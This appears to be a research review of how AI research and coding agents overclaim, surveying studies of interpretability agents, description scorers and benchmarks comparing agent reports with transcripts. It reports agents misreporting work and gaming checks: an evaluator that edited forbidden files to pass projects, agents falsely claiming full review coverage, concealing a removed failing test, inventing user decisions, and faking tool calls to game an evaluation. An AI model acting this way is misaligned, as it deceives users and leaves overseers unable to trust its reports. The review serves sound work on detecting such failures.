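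In the project on unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important, disregarding a control experiment that did not support this. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, whereas disabling an important circuit should have a larger effect. This result doesn't prove that the circuit is unimportant, because disabling random components can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the task.

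Sometimes the agent's test could not have failed. Tan, one of Bai's co-authors, describes a "validation" step that only checked whether each component of the circuit was on the list the agent had been allowed to choose from. The step ran no experiment on the model, and any circuit drawn from that list would pass, including a random one.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of three case studies, describes similar mismatches. Agents claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove components and measure the effect, when the code contained none. They also described checks as causal validation when the checks involved no intervention. Bai, Holtzman and Tan think the agents know the vocabulary of research but not what its procedures involve. If so, an agent that wrongly reports a result as "validated" may be misunderstanding the term rather than deceiving, but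 it misleads readers just as much.

The instructions may have made positive conclusions more likely. In the sarcasm project, the agent's assigned task was to identify "a precise circuit" that reproduces the model's recognition of sarcasm, which presumes that there is one. Bai and colleagues included open questions partly to see whether agents would report null results, but to report one here, an agent would have had to reject part of its assignment.

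### Numbers with the wrong description

In the acronym project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between logits. MechEvalAgent repeated the work on the full dataset, as instructed, and got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and the agent had not said so.

This shortcut made the result look slightly worse, so the agent wasn't exaggerating its success, but its report implied that it had used more data than it had. With 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes the 0.72 found on the full dataset. If the agent had reported the sample size and that interval, the replication would have been consistent with its report.

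In the project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as the average across the whole task, but the figure came from the translation subtask alone. If there had been four subtasks and the other three had shown no effect, the average would have been about 0.03. A human grader noticed the error, but MechEvalAgent missed it.

Errors like this are easy to miss because the number does appear in the agent's own results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that such errors are common in papers by general AI research agents, which work on subjects such as quantum computing and materials science. They checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

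Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers in their data. They built a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the stored result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a claim that fails this check isn't necessarily false. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims than the stricter checker did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

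### How often projects failed the checks

The table gives failure rates for the items in Bai and colleagues' checklist that bear most directly on overclaiming.

| Fault | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Conclusions contradict the recorded results | 3.3% |
| Code leaves out part of the plan | 23.3% |
| Effects are negligible | 6.7% |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3% |
| Main results have no measure of uncertainty | 80.0% |
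| Code computes something other than what it should | 66.7% |
| Replicated numbers differ by more than 5% | 36.7% |
| Replication reaches different conclusions | 3.3% |

The low rate of contradictory conclusions, one project in 30, leaves out two cases. The project counted must be the indirect-object replication, since its printed evaluation marks this item as failed. The first omitted case is the circuit that mattered less than random components. MechEvalAgent noted that this result contradicted the agent's claim, but the complaint was probably counted as a lack of justification. The second is the mislabeled +0.13, which MechEvalAgent didn't notice.

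At least 3 of the 20 agent projects reported something that their own results contradicted. This counts only the cases that Bai and colleagues chose to describe. Even if exactly three projects did so, a sample of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%.

The last two rows of the table seem to conflict. Numbers changed noticeably in 11 projects, but the conclusions changed in only one. Most conclusions may have been robust enough to survive different numbers, or the model, which wrote both sets of conclusions, may have read weak results optimistically both times. Replication by the same model is good at finding unstable numbers but much worse at finding a bias in interpretation that both runs share.

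Bai and colleagues also report that 80% of projects failed at least one coherence item. The same share gave no measure of uncertainty, so every project that failed any coherence item also failed that one. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how many reports were inconsistent. For most of these projects, missing error bars may have been the only coherence problem.

All 20 agent projects failed the item on error bars, compared with 4 of the 10 human projects. From this sample, the agent's true failure rate is probably at least 86%. Without error bars, readers of these reports had no statistical guide to which results were solid, which is a serious fault in a study of confidence.

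Agents and humans differed little on the checklist as a whole. On average, the agents' replications passed 75.0% of the items, their open-ended projects 75.7%, and the human repositories 78.9%. The human average leaves out the four items on following instructions, which the agents usually passed, so the gap on the shared items is somewhat larger. One human repository contained no code for two experiments that its paper reports, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open. Without that code, nobody can check the two experiments, though they may still have been run. The human projects also had larger codebases, so there was more that could fail.

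The agents in this study are from an earlier generation, but newer models have similar problems in other fields. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), the benchmark behind Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, an AI judge found that 85 of 135 agent-written papers contained numbers that contradict the evidence. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and setup, twice as many passed the integrity check.

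### How reliable the evaluator was

Three human experts graded the same 30 projects with the same checklist, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project. They found 87 issues, of which MechEvalAgent found 67. It also reported 51 issues that the humans had not, mostly about whether code ran and whether results held up when repeated.

Bai and colleagues treat the 51 issues as ones that people overlooked, and some clearly were. For instance, the human grader found nothing wrong with the acronym project. In the project on how models represent uncertainty, a human grader criticized the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but MechEvalAgent checked the code and found that the switch happened only if the original model failed to load.

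Others were disagreements about the rules. The checklist penalizes redundant code, and MechEvalAgent counted blocks that the agent had copied to run on new inputs, but the humans didn't. MechEvalAgent and the humans agreed on this item in only 30–40% of projects, so they disagreed in 18 to 21. Those disagreements could account for more than a third of the 51 extra issues, and they have nothing to do with whether a report is true.

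The way Bai and colleagues combined results also raised the number of failures. They ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and marked an item as failed if any run failed it. If MechEvalAgent wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent runs wrongly fails it is 27%. If at least two runs had to fail the item, the chance would be about 3%. The real runs mostly agreed with each other, so the effect was probably smaller, but it raises all the failure rates.

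When Bai and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a majority vote, pass rates rose, and agreement with the human graders rose from a little over 80% to 89.4%. The failure rate for missing measures of uncertainty stayed at 80%, so that result doesn't depend on the strict rule.

Agreement above 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. Two graders who each passed three-quarters of the items at random would agree about 63% of the time.

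The three human graders were also authors of the paper, so they had an interest in the outcome. Only one of them graded each project, so there is no measure of how often two graders would have agreed. The same people rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's evaluations, and their ratings averaged at least 4.7 out of 5 on each of the three groups of items.

The justification for the strict rule is that MechEvalAgent's evaluations were sometimes too optimistic. Bai and colleagues noticed that it tended to avoid negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs, it sometimes played down negative evidence or edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade editing them. The researchers then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. Even so, when told to rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some of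 the functions or changed its copy without reporting it. If an evaluator repairs a broken experiment and then passes it, the report looks better supported than it is.

### Reading the report without the code

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent to find out how much the code mattered. One had access to only the final report. The other had access to all the files but couldn't run anything, and it skipped the coherence items because they don't require running code. The table shows how often each version agreed with the human graders.

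| | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| All files, no running | – | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The report-only version agrees with the humans about 45% of the time on average. Coin flips would agree about half the time on yes-or-no items, so agreement of 26% means the evaluator usually gave the opposite answer. Its errors were mostly failing grades on things it could not check, rather than missed faults. For example, it decided that 60% of projects left out steps needed to repeat the experiment, while the full version found no such project. An evaluator that could not see the code should have abstained on that item, but the checklist required a pass or a fail.

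On coherence, the report-only version agreed with the humans almost as often as the full version did. But by far the most common coherence fault was a missing measure of uncertainty, which anyone can see from the report, so this agreement is only weak evidence that a careful reader can spot an overclaim from the text alone. The full version also found that the agent's code left out part of its plan in seven of the 30 projects, while the report-only version found no such omissions.

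## Feature descriptions scored by a test that penalizes qualifications

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features per layer, so experts can't check every description by hand the way Bai and colleagues' graders checked projects. Researchers usually grade the descriptions with automatic scorers. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to improve on descriptions written in one pass, in a project that began in fall 2025 at SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research. The agent had tools for finding exceptions to its own hypotheses, but it drifted towards short, unqualified descriptions because those scored better.

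### Detection and fuzzing scores

The one-pass method and the scorers come from Delphi, a software library released with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). Delphi's prompt to the explaining model calls for a short answer and forbids lists of possible interpretations, so the model can't easily report that two interpretations fit.

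In detection scoring, another language model, the judge, reads the description and a few short texts and decides whether each text activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate it, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 100 random texts that don't, so guessing scores 50%. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used, the judge evaluates marked tokens instead of whole texts.

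To compute Delphi's embedding score, which doesn't require verdicts, a small model converts the description and the texts into lists of numbers. The score measures how reliably the activating texts are closer to the description than the other texts are.

These scores track quality to some extent. Across 81 descriptions, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

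### Nineteen failures among fifty descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from one autoencoder, trained on layer 20 of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. They wanted one or two sentences that cover most of a feature's activations, survive attempts to break them, have a clear scope, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen descriptions (38%) failed:

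| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists tokens but misses a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | Misses that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Uses 89 words where 14 would do |

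The same two researchers set the criteria and did the grading. With 50 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. The three unclear descriptions aren't overclaims. Seven descriptions missed an effect on the output, which Delphi was unlikely to find because it doesn't check which words a feature promotes.

### Tools for finding exceptions

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, and it could write its own test sentences. It used them in four ways:

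- **Positive tests** use sentences that should activate the feature.
- **Negative tests** use sentences that should not.
- **Contrastive tests** use pairs of sentences that differ only in the supposed trigger.
- **Break tests** use awkward cases designed to falsify the hypothesis.

In one negative test, the agent wrote sentences about music videos for a feature that seemed to respond to "video". The results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not videos in general. The agent could also steer Gemma by raising or lowering a feature's activation while Gemma generates text, to see how the text changes. It could also run the scorer on a draft description.

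These tools corrected some of Delphi's errors. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. However, the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimated that their one-pass method costs $200 per million features.

### Experts with the lowest scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three sets of descriptions for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set by hand, using their own test prompts and steering on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features.

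| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The summary of the study sets the experts' 58% on detection against the other two methods' overall averages, which makes the gap look larger than it is.)

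Delphi and the agent are effectively tied. The experts' deficit is too large to be luck, even with 27 features. If all three methods were equally likely to come first on each feature, the experts would come first on at most one feature in about one of every 4,000 comparisons of this size. But all the features come from one autoencoder, and Haiku judged every description, so the gap might be different with another autoencoder or judge.

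### Why a qualification seldom pays

Delphi described one feature as the phrase "so far", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their description scored 59%.

Any text that contains "so far" fits both descriptions, so a judge that applied either one correctly would have accepted it. The score could only have fallen to 59% if Haiku mistakenly rejected many texts that contain "so far" or mistakenly accepted many that contain none of the three phrases. The detection prompt that Paulo and colleagues print could contribute to these mistakes, since it refers to "mislabeled" tokens although detection doesn't mark any tokens.

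The experts' descriptions were longer partly because the experts had looked at weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than strong ones. This is probably because activation measures how well the network's internal state matches the feature's direction. A very strong match usually requires the concept itself, so the texts with the strongest activations look alike. A weak match can come from a related concept, or from unrelated ones whose directions partly overlap with the feature's. A feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, as when a feature for math doesn't respond to algebra.

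Adding detail to a description can raise its score if the detail covers weak activations. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a description based on the strongest activations mentioned only buffers and scored 74% on detection. A version based on the whole range of activations added cushions and the television character Buffy, and scored 93%.

Details that exclude cases are much less likely to raise the score, because the random texts seldom contain those cases. Suppose the word "video" appears in one text in 500. A sample of 100 random texts has an 82% chance of not containing it, so adding "only as recorded evidence" would raise the score by about 0.1 percentage points on average. If the longer wording makes the judge wrongly reject 5 of the 100 activating texts, the score falls by 2.5 points.

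Adding a word such as "usually" to a description doesn't raise its score. If a feature activates on 70% of texts that mention a month, a yes-or-no judge does best by answering yes to all of them, whether the description says "usually" or "always". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had added notes to 70 of them, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". A pipeline that keeps only the short label loses these notes.

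### Forty-five rephrasings and an unused tool

On one feature, the agent tested four theories over five rounds and then rephrased its description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without running another experiment. A gain that small may be noise, since a score of 80% on a test of 200 texts has a standard error of 2.8 points. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that fuzzing scores for individual features are unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changes. Detection scores change little when the explanation is reworded, but they vary with the random choice of texts.

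The scores also influenced the researchers' choices. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Nobody had trained the agent on the scores, so the pressure to score well came only from its access to the scorer and the revised instructions.

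The agent also rarely used steering, the tool for finding a feature's effect on the output. About 15% of the features that the researchers looked at are better explained by that effect. But describing the effect doesn't help a judge predict which texts activate the feature. The experts wrote that one feature anticipates a word related to applications, and their description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

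An agent can overclaim in this way even when it understands the evidence. It can find a real exception and then leave it out because the shorter description scores better, much as a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing. Some of the agent's bad descriptions had other causes. It forgot early findings during long runs, and several times it reached a correct explanation and then refined it into a worse one. Its wrong descriptions tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's were vague.

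### Poor descriptions, messy features or a weak judge

The experts' descriptions may simply have predicted activations less well. One of them, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative description would score near 50%, so this one made the judge's answers worse than chance. The description reportedly held up in manual testing, but "nonstandard" is vague enough that other readers might struggle with it too. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better by their own five criteria, but the experts wrote the descriptions to meet those criteria, so this assessment isn't independent evidence.

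The experts' embedding scores were within two points of the other methods' scores, which suggests that their descriptions had roughly the right content and lost points when Haiku had to turn them into verdicts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may be the limit, because many have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the related point that scoring one-sentence explanations makes it hard to separate their quality from how interpretable the feature is. The average scores can be broken down by how much of a feature's activation falls on its most common token:

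| Share on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

All three methods do worse on the most diffuse features, so messy features probably limit the scores. But they can't explain why the experts did worse than Delphi, because the experts trailed it by 19.5 points on the most concentrated features and by 16.7 on the most diffuse.

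Other research finds that some features are messy, though fewer than the study implies. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write texts similar to those that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Among 1,347 features of Gemma-2-2B with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, but Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the work as showing that most interpretable features have this problem. The true share could be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

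The remaining explanation is the judge, which is the most likely cause in the "so far" case. Haiku judged all three sets of descriptions and also wrote the ones for Delphi and the agent, so it may have found its own style easier to apply. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that current Delphi marks the same position in every non-activating fuzzing text, but Haiku was at least reading the descriptions, because a judge that relied on this cue would have scored all three methods alike. Rescoring the same 27 sets of descriptions with a stronger model would be a cheap way to find out how much of the gap was due to Haiku.

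### Scoring the cases that a qualification excludes

A test can reward an accurate qualification only if it includes cases that the qualification rules out. For the "video" feature, the test could use 50 texts about recorded evidence and 50 about music videos. A judge given only "video" would accept all 100 and score 50%, while one given "video as recorded evidence" could score 100%. A false qualification would lower the score. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that explanations tend to be too broad, so they use similarity to choose harder counterexamples.

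McCann proposes drawing the hard cases from similar features. The judge would compare a text that activates only the described feature with one that activates only a similar feature. A label that fits both, such as "plural nouns", which experts gave to 101 different features, would score about 50%. McCann hasn't tried this with a judge, and it would cost roughly 32 times as much as detection.

Testing only on hard cases would encourage long lists of rare exceptions, so the score also needs to reflect how often each case occurs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether common scores fall when a description covers twice as many inputs as it should. For a feature that activates on one text in 1,000, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to activating and non-activating texts, falls only from 100% to 99.95%, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. F1 falls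 this much only if the test keeps the natural proportions of the two kinds of text, and it would hardly change on a test with 100 of each.

Another option is to generate new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) beat earlier methods on this kind of test as well as on prediction. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests built only on generated inputs favor overly specific descriptions.

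Hedges would affect the score if the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the months example, a judge that answered 100% each time would have a Brier score of 0.30, and one that treated "usually" as 70% would have a score of 0.21 (lower is better).

For features that act on the output, the score has to test a predicted effect. In Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring, Gemma writes text with and without a change to the feature. The score measures how much more likely a judge finds the description given the altered text than given the unaltered text. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring. An agent graded this way would have had a reason to use its steering tool.

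## Agents' final reports compared with their transcripts

A scorer grades a description without checking whether the agent ran the experiments behind it. Checking this requires comparing the agent's final report with its transcript. Researchers have made this comparison at scale for coding agents. Those agents' error rates don't carry over directly to interpretability agents, but both kinds of agent make a long series of tool calls and then write an account of them, often for someone who won't read the transcript.

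### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on a benchmark, OverclaimBench. Each agent had to review 100 to 519 files and write a short brief. Three of the five scenarios involved code, one mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

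The researchers define overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of its work. A program searches the tool results for lines that occur in only one file and counts a file as touched if it finds at least one such line. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the report alongside a list of the untouched files and decides whether the agent claimed full coverage, disclosed the gap or didn't mention it. This second step still requires a judgment about wording. When the researchers repeated it eight times, the verdict stayed the same for 91% of the incomplete runs, so the judge is consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes each time.

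Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap.

| Outcome | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and left it out | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed full coverage | 35.9% | 58.2% |

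In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The prompt had asked agents to explain how they scoped the review, so the report should have mentioned the unopened modules. Some agents did explain their scope properly. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones the main gap.

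The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but its reports didn't mention the incomplete coverage in another 66%. A check for false statements alone would have ranked it as the most honest model.

These figures probably understate the problem, because the test for a touched file is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had read only 57% of the lines. This could not count as an overclaim because the model had touched every file. In about 150 runs, the agent touched every file without reading every line.

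### Missed defects and honest reports

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, in each scenario. In runs where the agent falsely claimed full coverage, it missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate in runs where it touched every file.

Skipped files, not the false claim, account for most of the difference in missed defects. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. The runs that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the work was good, but its readers know that defects may remain, whereas readers of a false claim of full coverage have no reason to look further.

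### Delegation to subagents

In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the work to. Each condition had 600 runs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs | 57% | 33% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 81% | 94% |
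| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. That is true of the incomplete runs. But far more runs touched every file with subagents, so a user who doesn't know which runs are incomplete would still receive fewer misleading reports.

The type of misleading report also changed. Among incomplete runs, false claims of full coverage fell from 61% to 50%, while omissions rose from about 20% to 44%. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped, because it works from their summaries. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An interpretability agent that assigns each attention head to a different subagent would have the same problem when it summarizes the circuit.

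### Why real sessions show lower rates

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked at about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own use. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent was doing what Zhang calls overselling, which means that its messages would give a reasonable user a materially better impression of the work than the transcript supported.

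The headline rate of severe overselling is about 2% of sessions, but the rate was 1.8% in SWE-chat and 0.1% in Transluce's sessions, or about 1% overall. The 80% figure measures something different.

The 80.4% counts only incomplete runs. Of all OverclaimBench runs, 55% ended in a misleading report. Zhang's comparable measure is overselling of any severity, found in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from SWE-chat by a different method. They annotated 435 work reports by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them.

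Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Honest mistakes didn't qualify, and neither did cases where the transcript left the severity unclear. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also argued against each severe verdict. But strictness is only part of the explanation, because the rubric Zhang published treats a report of steps that never occurred as flagrant. A claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one would probably have counted as severe.

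The tasks differ as well. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work. Many real sessions involve smaller jobs that an agent can finish. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Over 12 runs, most configurations never reported success after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice.

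Omissions are also harder to find in real sessions. OverclaimBench starts from a known list of files, so a program can compute what the agent skipped. Zhang's judge had to detect that something was missing from a long transcript, which Zhang found harder than detecting a false statement.

Explaining 64 attention heads one by one is more like reviewing files than fixing a small bug, because the task is long and repetitive, and an interpretability agent can skip heads without anything visibly breaking. OverclaimBench is therefore probably the closer comparison, although its exact rates depend on its five scenarios.

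### Whether agents know that their reports mislead

OverclaimBench's definition of overclaiming requires only that the contrary evidence was in the agent's context, not that the agent knew about it. In some sessions, the agent's written reasoning shows whether it knew. In one that Zhang reproduces, an agent converting a set of software tests removed one because it was failing. The agent wrote in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed", but its summary marked the conversion as complete and didn't mention the removal.

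Other false reports may be honest mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof that contained an error and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the wrong step correctly without noting the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the wrong step was the only one without one. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. Haklay and colleagues' agent ran a similar risk when it explained a circuit that its language model had memorized.

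A third kind of case is harder to classify. In a SWE-chat session, a tool for asking the user questions returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice the user had supposedly made. It then saved these invented decisions in a file for other agents to follow. The reasoning doesn't show that the agent knew the answers were invented, but the empty replies gave it no basis for them. Zhang's rubric treats this as fabrication, which seems right, since the file would mislead a reader just as much whether or not the agent knew.

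### What readers get from a report

Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log.

Low coverage isn't overclaiming, because summaries are meant to be selective, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether an unmentioned action was routine or was a null result that the explanation needed to address. Coverage was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so low coverage can't be used to identify those sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. One of their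 two measures based on language models failed when they checked it by hand, and they drew no conclusions from it.

Readers also tend to go along with an agent. Anthropic ran a trial with 50 analysts in which it randomly assigned the conclusion the agent leaned toward. The analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, even though it carried no information about which conclusion was right.

Software users get some independent evidence of whether an agent's report is true, because broken code eventually fails. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent said it had fixed some missing database tables. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and challenged the agent, which then found that its new routine discarded every command. A wrong explanation of an attention head produces no error message, so its reader may never have a reason to challenge it.

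### Checking an interpretability run

The method behind OverclaimBench would work well for some claims about interpretability experiments. Suppose an agent reports that it patched all 18 heads in a circuit on 40 prompts each. A program could read the tool calls, list the heads that the agent patched, and count the prompts. It would find any reported experiment that the agent never ran, just as OverclaimBench finds files that an agent never opened. It could also separate explanations based on causal interventions from those based only on observation, as Khan and colleagues did when they inspected Claude Code's runs. It would also detect the missing ablation studies that Bai and colleagues found by reading code.

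The program would not catch a wrong inference from an experiment the agent actually ran. If HyVE had run the test it planned for the spam circuit, seen performance drop and declared its hypothesis confirmed, every action and number in its report would match the transcript, even though that test could not rule out the simpler explanation. A transcript check would also pass MAIA's conclusion about a bowtie that the image editor had failed to remove, unless the checker looked at the edited image.

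Wrong inferences may be the larger problem. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them:

- **Misreported observations:** 45 claims (13%) got an action, a number or a check result wrong. Only 13 of these were about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed.
- **Intermediate results treated as proof:** 56 claims (17%) inferred that something worked from a step or test that didn't establish it.
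- **Unsupported causes:** 25 claims (7%) presented a possible cause as an established one.

Most of the rest overstated how complete the work was or which conditions it handled. The sample overrepresents problems that users can notice, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a test that never ran, so the true share of invented actions could be higher.

One of the unsupported causes concerned an app that played no sound. The agent blamed one component in a chain of several. Bypassing a larger part of the chain later restored the sound, which showed that the fault was somewhere in that part but not in which component. An interpretability agent makes the same mistake if it disables a group of attention heads, sees a behavior disappear, and attributes the behavior to just one of them.

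A language model that reads the whole transcript can catch some errors of inference. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks a report claim by claim for each type of fault they had identified. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their hand-annotated reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These scores exclude claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the records, and those claims are likely to be the hardest.

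Interpretability would be harder for such a detector, which would have to identify when an experiment can't distinguish between two mechanisms. Even Khan and colleagues' human raters agreed only weakly on how well HyVE's planned tests fitted its hypotheses.

Both methods also depend on an accurate transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs an interpretability agent should therefore record tool calls and results itself, in a log the agent can't edit.

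## Prompts and workflows that ask agents to hedge or abstain

A protected log lets a reader check what an agent did, but only after the agent has written its explanation. Researchers can also change the agent's instructions or workflow so that it writes a more careful explanation, without retraining the language model. Most of the evidence comes from agents that do other work, such as fixing software, so we are less certain how much each remedy would help an interpretability agent.

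### Asking for a probability

An agent can state how likely its answer is to be right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 hard software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent wrote a fix. A second agent, built on the same model, read the fix, explored the code and estimated the chance that the fix was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Ranking score |
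|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a correct fix gets a higher estimate than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The estimates were far too high and nearly useless for choosing which fixes to recheck. Estimates made before any fix existed ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. A fluent explanation of an attention head could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

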